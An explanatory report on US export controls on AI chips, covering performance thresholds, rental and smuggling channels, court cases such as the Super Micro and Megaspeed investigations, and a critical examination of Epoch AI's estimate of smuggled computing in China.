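# AI compute outside the reach of national rules: how it arises, why local compliance does not contain it, and how the gaps could be closed

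## What the rules on AI chips cover and what they leave out

Export controls are government rules that forbid shipping certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Their main target is China, which is on a US list of arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5) along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and others. BIS justifies the controls on the grounds that advanced computing helps China's armed forces and security services build better weapons and surveillance systems.

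Much computing still falls outside these rules. Smugglers carry chips across borders, companies rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries, Chinese factories make their own chips, and many ordinary graphics cards fall below the rules' performance threshold. Shadow deployment means running AI models on hardware that a given set of rules does not cover, whether or not anyone breaks a law. How it arises depends on what the rules regulate, and they regulate less than the phrase "AI chip controls" suggests.

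### Training, inference and the places for a check

Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output fits the data. Training a leading model uses many thousands of chips at once. Inference, which is running the trained model to produce output, can take far fewer, and a small model needs only one. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for that arithmetic.

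Training and inference place different demands on a chip. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, explain that training needs fast links between chips so that they don't have to wait for each other's data, while inference on long texts depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its computing units. A chip that is poor for training can therefore be quite good for inference, and this difference has mattered a great deal for how companies have designed chips around the rules.

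Safety gating is any check that can block a use of a model. The most familiar checks are part of the provider's service. When someone uses a commercial chatbot, each request goes to the provider's computers, where the company can identify the customer, monitor the traffic and have the model refuse. These checks work only because the model stays on the company's machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it without going through a provider. The model still refuses requests at first, as its developer trained it to, but anyone who has the parameters can retrain it to stop refusing.

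A function built into the chip or its firmware could also limit where the chip works, who can use it, or what it can be used for. These limits would still apply when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

Export controls restrict where chips may go and who may have them, but not what the chips may run. A licensed Nvidia H200 in an approved Chinese data centre can run a model with all its refusals removed without violating the controls, provided that no barred user is behind it. A smuggled H100 is a violation even if it runs a carefully safeguarded model.

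The rule on the H200 that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January has unusually detailed conditions, but none of them requires a test of what a model will do when asked. Before each shipment to China, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm their processing performance, memory bandwidth and capacity, and link speed. The buyer must describe its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, meaning its checks on who its own customers are, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Military and weapons uses remain prohibited. One condition restricts who may hold a model. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass weights trained on them to users whom the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

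Under the most recent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip's legal position depends partly on what it runs. Data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies now need a licence, except where the computing serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for a shop or a social network. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. But the exporter satisfies the exemption by filing information with BIS, and the exemption distinguishes between kinds of product, so it excludes a careful text generator just as it excludes a reckless one.

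Bills before Congress would not change this much. The introduced version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would require exported chips to support location verification, a technical test of whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A draft FRONTIER Act addresses model safety, but through federal standards for developers of powerful models, and it was still a proposal in November (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). As of early December 2026, no US export rule in force requires anyone to check a model for safety before a chip runs it, and no manufacturer appears to sell a chip that performs such a check.

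### How a rule defines a class of chips

BIS describes chips by measurable properties rather than by product name, because a manufacturer could rename a product. These descriptions appear in numbered entries on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full text of 3A090, with this definition:

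TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The industry counts each of these steps as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can often handle twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length offsets that difference. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data are often advertised but do not count.

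For the H100, Blablová and Rahman list 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800.

The strictest tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip that do the computing (strictly, those made with non-planar transistors). Without this test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, for the customer to wire together. A chip just short of 4,800 stays out of the top tier only if it has at least 811 square millimetres of this silicon (4,800 divided by 5.92), which is close to the largest single piece that current factories can print and makes the chip expensive for its performance.

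A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers two more groups of chips: those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.c controls the fast stacked memory that accelerators depend on. Under entry 4A090, a computer's classification follows from the chip inside it. Law-firm accounts of the November 2026 rule describe changes to destinations, customers and factories, but not to the TPP or density thresholds.

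The following table compares the TPP of four chips, calculated from the speeds in Blablová and Rahman, with two limits: 4,800 for the top tier, and 21,000, below which the January 2026 rule lets BIS consider exports to China case by case.

| Chip (release year) | 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Below 21,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 | Yes |
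| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 1,307 | 20,912 | 4.4 | Yes, barely |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 | No |

For shadow deployment, these figures matter less than the exemption for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Neither tier applies to these chips, so gaming and workstation cards under that limit are exempt however dense they are. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the resulting three-part test of performance, density and intended market to more than 900 products. Its analysts point out that the rule as written would require a licence even for a general-purpose processor that passed the thresholds, although BIS may not have intended this.

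### Chips designed to fit

Chip designers can also use a published threshold to work out what they may still sell, and Nvidia has done so repeatedly. The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had a processing speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then brought out the A800 for China, which matched the A100's processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Slower links are a drawback in large training runs but matter much less for inference on a few chips.

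In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed condition with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) recounts. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence because of their processing speed alone. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, falls just under two of the limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400 for the lower tier. It has the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, against a relevant limit of 3.2.

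TPP does not account for memory, and Nvidia used that gap too. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it moves data to and from its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against roughly 3,300. This speed, called memory bandwidth, matters greatly for inference. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them reduced models such as the H20. BIS seems to have learned from this, since its January 2026 rule on the H200 limits memory bandwidth (to less than 6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as TPP.

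### The grounds on which a state claims reach

An advanced AI chip sold abroad may never enter the United States. A factory in Taiwan can make it, and another company can build it into a server elsewhere in Asia and ship it straight to the buyer. American rules can still apply, because a state can claim authority on grounds other than location.

Territory is the oldest and least disputed basis for jurisdiction, and it lets a government control what enters, leaves or crosses its soil. Malaysia relied on it in July 2025, when it began requiring permits for high-performance American chips that pass through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

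A state can regulate its own people and companies even when they are abroad. The October 2022 rule restricted what "US persons" could do to support certain Chinese chip activities anywhere in the world, even where no American product was involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A buyer's nationality determines whether it needs a licence, not whether the United States has authority over the sale. BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm counts as Chinese.

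US control over chips made abroad rests mainly on the origin of the technology. Under the US foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad falls under American control if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so the rules cover nearly the whole industry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that after BIS listed 13 Chinese chip-design entities in October 2023, foreign factories needed a US licence to send them the chips those entities had ordered. The National Law Review (2026), in its account of the November rule, notes that a controlled chip remains subject to US rules after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

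Suppose a dealer in Singapore sells a server with Taiwanese-made H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. No American takes part, and the goods never enter the United States. The United States still claims authority over the sale because of the technology in the chips, and the sale needs a licence because the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China. The dealer might still sell without one. Singapore and Malaysia have no general duty to enforce American export law, and BIS can't act until it finds out about the sale.

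### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, created the first controls aimed at AI chips and applied them to China. A year later, BIS's revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the link-speed test. BIS had seen Chinese buyers go through third countries, so it also extended the licence requirement to more than forty destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

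In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for favoured countries. It also added a control on the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning powerful models whose developers had not published the weights. Like the chip controls, this restricted where the weights could go. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS states that the rule was never enforced.

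Policy on sales to China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed so that it would not need one. By July Nvidia had announced that the licences would be granted. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. The January 2026 rule replaced BIS's presumption of refusal for such exports with case-by-case review, and capped sales to China at half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers. Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by May, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), but they held off buying after guidance from their own government.

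Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-generation products to China then reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. On 17 November 2026 the company said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. So Beijing has also been restricting these chips, to push its companies towards domestic ones.

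The rule on remote access took effect two days after Nvidia's announcement. It requires licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (sending a chip to a user or country other than the declared one), and it formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule.

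The new rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older rules use "artificial intelligence", because the White House told federal agencies to change their vocabulary in an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order does not change the legal scope of existing definitions. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of the sort described above.

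Congress may soon add to these rules. In early December, three bills were on their way into the annual defence act. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Chip Security Act would target smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to the bills. The defence act itself had yet to pass.

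### Four channels of shadow deployment

Hardware gets beyond these rules through four channels. Their legal status differs, and for two of them it depends on details that are easy to miss.

| Channel | What happens | Under US law | Under other countries' law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | Someone sends a controlled chip to a buyer or country without the required licence | Unlawful | Malaysia also requires its own permit for American chips, including those in transit; elsewhere it varies |
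| Rented | A company from China or another D:5 country uses controlled chips in a data centre abroad | Since 19 November 2026, supplying a large volume requires a licence; small volumes generally do not | Depends on the host country |
| Made elsewhere | A supplier outside US control designs and makes the chip | Contested for Chinese chips; unlawful if a front company has a foreign factory make restricted ones | Lawful in China; Taiwan restricts what its factories may make for Chinese customers |
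| Below the threshold | Someone runs models on devices that 3A090 and 4A090 do not cover | Lawful for most buyers | Generally lawful |

The law has changed most on renting. A&O Shearman writes that before November 2026, Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely by renting capacity in other countries, including in Southeast Asia. BIS now maintains that part of this was never allowed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a passage in the new rule's preamble stating that the older controls already applied wherever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing. BIS advises companies that read the old text differently to report themselves. The law firm puts the word "clarification" in quotation marks, which is understandable given how openly the rental business had grown.

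Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese chip, has a TPP of about 12,000 on Blablová and Rahman's figures, three quarters that of an H100, and Chinese law does not discourage anyone from using it. But Blablová and Rahman write that US controls effectively blacklist Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world, since a company that adopts Huawei's chips risks American sanctions. The US again bases its claim to jurisdiction on the origin of the technology. The threat of sanctions can deter a bank in Dubai or a cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur, because they have American business to lose, but it has much less force inside China.

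Only devices below the threshold are treated as ordinary goods, and even they face some restrictions. A less strict entry on the control list, 3A991.p, starts at 8 trillion operations per second (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), and bans on particular users, such as weapons programmes, apply whatever the chip's performance. BIS can also restrict a product it previously allowed, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. That worked because a single American company sold the H20 and had to comply. A similar change would do little about graphics cards that people already own.

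## Smuggling through third countries: the cases and the estimates

Most of the smuggled chips in recent court cases were first bought through ordinary-looking orders from buyers outside China. The US rules depend on who the buyer is and where the goods are going, and the seller learns both mainly from the buyer. Smuggling AI chips therefore consists largely of making false statements, and much of the evidence comes from purchase orders, packing lists and emails.

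### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, produces most of them. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus install the chips, commonly eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors, memory and cooling. They sell the finished servers to data-centre operators, directly or through distributors and resellers, and freight companies carry the servers across one or more borders. The operators run their own programs on the servers or rent the servers to others.

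Smugglers can hide the real buyer at several points in a sale. The company that places the order may be a front for another buyer. A shipper may misstate what is in the boxes or where they are going. A genuine data-centre company may take delivery, switch on some of the servers and send the rest elsewhere. The last method is probably the hardest to notice, because an inspector who visits will find a real data centre with servers running.

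The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, models smuggling in much the same way in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In its model, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries, while front cloud companies buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers and re-export part of what they buy.

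The profits are large. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, includes one deal in which hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million in China. In another, hardware worth about $180 million sold for $230 million.

Many of the cases involve Malaysia and Singapore. Until November 2026 the United States required no licence to send these servers to most customers in either country. If a buyer falsely claimed that the servers would stay there, nobody had to ask BIS for permission.

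### The cases in court

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

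Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, the figure that made the headlines. Prosecutors expressly say that at least $510 million of those servers reached China, all in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI also quotes a passage from the case in which prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. On the government's account, more than $1.25 billion of servers therefore reached China, but prosecutors give both a date and a sum for only about a fifth of the $2.5 billion.

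Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse in place of servers that had already left. The manufacturer's auditors visited in August 2025. Prosecutors say some of the same replicas were displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker moving serial-number labels to prepare for it. If this is right, an inspector who checks only that the expected boxes are present can't tell whether anyone has diverted the real servers.

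Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* adds that the company is not a defendant and that it dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was postponed to March 2027. This is a single press report, and the date may be wrong. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or establish how many servers arrived.

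Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, is accused of a simpler scheme. Federal agents arrested him at the start of October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies forward the servers from there, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors allege, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024 alone. Lui faces three charges,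 which no court has yet tested.

The case of Hao Global, a company in Texas, is smaller but better established, because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. A court unsealed the records in December 2025. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company sat idle for a decade until October 2024. Over the next seven months it bought, or tried to buy, $160.8 million of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. The money came from China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney in Houston, who counted more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties there. Hsu misdescribed the goods on the shipping papers and routed them through Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors estimate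 that about $50 million worth reached China, again much less than the headline sum.

The same investigation led to two more arrests. Prosecutors accuse a New York man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. They accuse an executive in Virginia of helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the goods were bound for China. Agents seized more than $30 million of equipment from warehouses in New Jersey.

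Singapore has brought its own charges. CNAS notes that police there arrested three people in early 2025 over AI servers worth $390 million. Epoch AI lists two entries that seem to be halves of this case, since their values add up to exactly $390 million: Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, with about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, and a man named Li Ming, with about 5,600 worth $140 million. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports that by July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with fraud and other offences over server purchases. The alleged fraud is lying to buy the servers, and Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so even a conviction would not by itself establish that the servers reached China.

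In 2026, Taiwanese investigators looked into Super Micro's staff in Taiwan and searched the homes of six people. Prosecutors later indicted nine people over the smuggling of B300 chips, which are newer than the Nvidia chips in the American cases. Tom's Hardware reports that Super Micro denies its offices were raided and says it gave the investigators access.

| Case | Value of purchases or shipments | Amount that authorities expressly say reached China | Legal position |
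|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (US) | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade (US) | Over $300 million | Over $300 million | Owner charged and arrested |
| Hao Global (US) | $160.8 million, including attempted purchases | About $50 million | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Server fraud cases, apparently including Aperia (Singapore) | $390 million | None | Charges of fraud |
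| B300 case (Taiwan) | Not public | Not public | Nine people indicted |

These cases came to light slowly. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, but the public learned of it in March 2026. Much of the money in the Earthmade case moved in 2024, nearly two years before the indictment. Any count of known smuggling is therefore out of date when it is published, and is likely to grow for years afterwards even if no more chips are smuggled.

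### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list of cases, but no prosecutor has charged it. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its current name in 2023. Its assets grew about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*.

The suspicion rests largely on two figures that Bloomberg reported and Epoch AI quotes. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. That leaves about 50,000, or more than a third, unaccounted for.

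The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site the catalogue did not cover, and Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully to customers outside China. The two figures may also use different methods, since one comes from import records and the other from converting servers and racks into GPUs. But 50,000 advanced chips are worth well over a billion dollars, and a company would not normally leave that much equipment idle for long. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and in November 2026 it hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

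Singapore's police began their inquiry in February 2025, on their own initiative. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs states that the companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police are trying to find out whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but they warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The ministry also complains that Super Micro, whose records the police wanted, gave only limited cooperation, and that the American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests.

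American investigators have published even less. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement on an open investigation, which is unusual. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected it together with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement mentions no charges and identifies neither the chips nor the regulations at issue. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the two departments also counted 17 defendants in six investigations across their wider effort.

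A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six associated companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will normally refuse these seven a licence, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule, notes that the rule does not state that diversion took place. One of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and denied ever redirecting controlled chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

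Even the effect of the listing is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that it will hardly affect Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to goods made abroad with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the listing should still cut the company off from those. The second reading seems more convincing for AI accelerators, though the omission may still matter for weaker foreign-made chips.

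### How Epoch AI arrives at 660,000

Prosecutions show that smuggling happens and how, but they alone can't show its scale. In April 2026, Epoch AI gave a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and about 3% of the world's.

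Epoch averaged two estimates. One covers chips leaving legitimate channels ("diversion"), and the other covers the grey market inside China ("resale"). Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be roughly equal.

The diversion estimate begins with a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the H100e total. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e, assuming the whole $2.5 billion went to China, and Megaspeed for about 111,000, assuming every missing chip went there. Counting only the $510 million in the Super Micro case and excluding Megaspeed reduces the total to about 59,000 H100e.

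Epoch does not take the list at face value. In its simulation, the amount diverted in the Super Micro case varies between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and the number of Megaspeed chips between zero and 50,000. A further discount, with a median of 20%, allows for false or exaggerated reports. These corrections reduce the count, but the next step raises it by far more:

total smuggled = known smuggling ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known.

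Nobody has measured the share of smuggling that is detected, which is the denominator in Epoch's estimate. Epoch assumes that it is most likely about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It bases this on detection rates for other hidden offences, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a repeat exporter can look for earlier shipments in years of invoices, whereas finding a parcel of drugs reveals only that parcel.

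The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of about 25%, that implies about 130,000 H100e of known smuggling after Epoch's discounts. Simple division, without simulation, then gives the following totals.

| Share of smuggling that becomes known | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Every row uses the same known cases, so the eightfold difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from the assumed rate. That assumption also accounts for most of the width of Epoch's published interval for diversion (180,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch writes that the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between the low rates and the high ones.

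The 25% figure implies that 400,000 H100e have escaped notice, if 130,000 are known and the total is 530,000. Smuggling that many would take nearly three more operations the size of the Super Micro case, or about 225 the size of Hao Global. Several undiscovered operations as large as Super Micro seem unlikely, because sales that large show up in a supplier's accounts and attract auditors, though one such scheme ran for about two years before anyone outside the investigation heard of it. Hundreds of small operations seem more plausible, given how many small sellers reporters have found in China.

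The Earthmade case is a small test of Epoch's estimate, because it became public five months later. At the price in the purchase order, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 H100s if each server held eight. (The true figure in H100e would differ because some of the chips were older A100s.) Epoch's model predicts that previously unknown operations will come to light, and this one did, but it adds only about 3% to the total from alleged cases. Many more cases like it, or one very large one, would be needed to support a detection rate of 25%.

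The resale estimate doesn't use the detection rate, but it relies on other guesses. Following CNAS, Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. On that basis, Epoch puts the number of vendors in 2024 between 38 and 150. The range for sales per vendor is much wider, from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, the midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips for 2024.

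For 2025, Epoch widens the range of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also allows for some very large dealers from April to July, when Nvidia couldn't sell its H20 to China and the Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch then scales up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers a journalist could find and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

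Reporters describe many sellers who sold dozens of chips a month, and one vendor described orders for 200 or 300 at a time. These quantities are far too small to train a leading model but more than enough to run one, so small dealers may matter more for shadow deployment than their share of the total suggests.

Epoch combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000, despite the weighting. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging those values with ordinary draws raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either estimate's own lower bound, because the average is low only when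 both draws are low.

That narrowing is justified only if the two estimates err independently, and they probably don't. Both rely on the same few newspaper investigations and include several of the same deals. Epoch notes that some of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale in China may be the same ones in the Super Micro indictment. The lower bound looks too high. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but if Megaspeed can account for its chips and only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, the known cases add up to only about 100,000. For the total to exceed 300,000, at least two-thirds of it would then have to be smuggling that nobody has seen.

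### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two other groups have published estimates, and all three appear to agree fairly well. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

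| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch assumes that 83% of the chips in 2024 were H100s or H200s, against 67% in the CNAS model, where the rest were A100s with about a third of an H100's capacity. For 2025, Epoch assumes a larger share of B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk does. It has some evidence for this, since the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular chip on the grey market and the easiest to get. ChinaTalk's total is also slightly inconsistent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 as one H100e. Epoch converts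 the same chips to 103,000 H100e, which would bring ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS result for 2024 and runs a similar simulation for 2025, Epoch takes the resale half of its model largely from CNAS, and all three depend on much the same press reports. ChinaTalk also shows how much a single case can matter. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of the Super Micro indictment, which added information about smuggling that had already happened.

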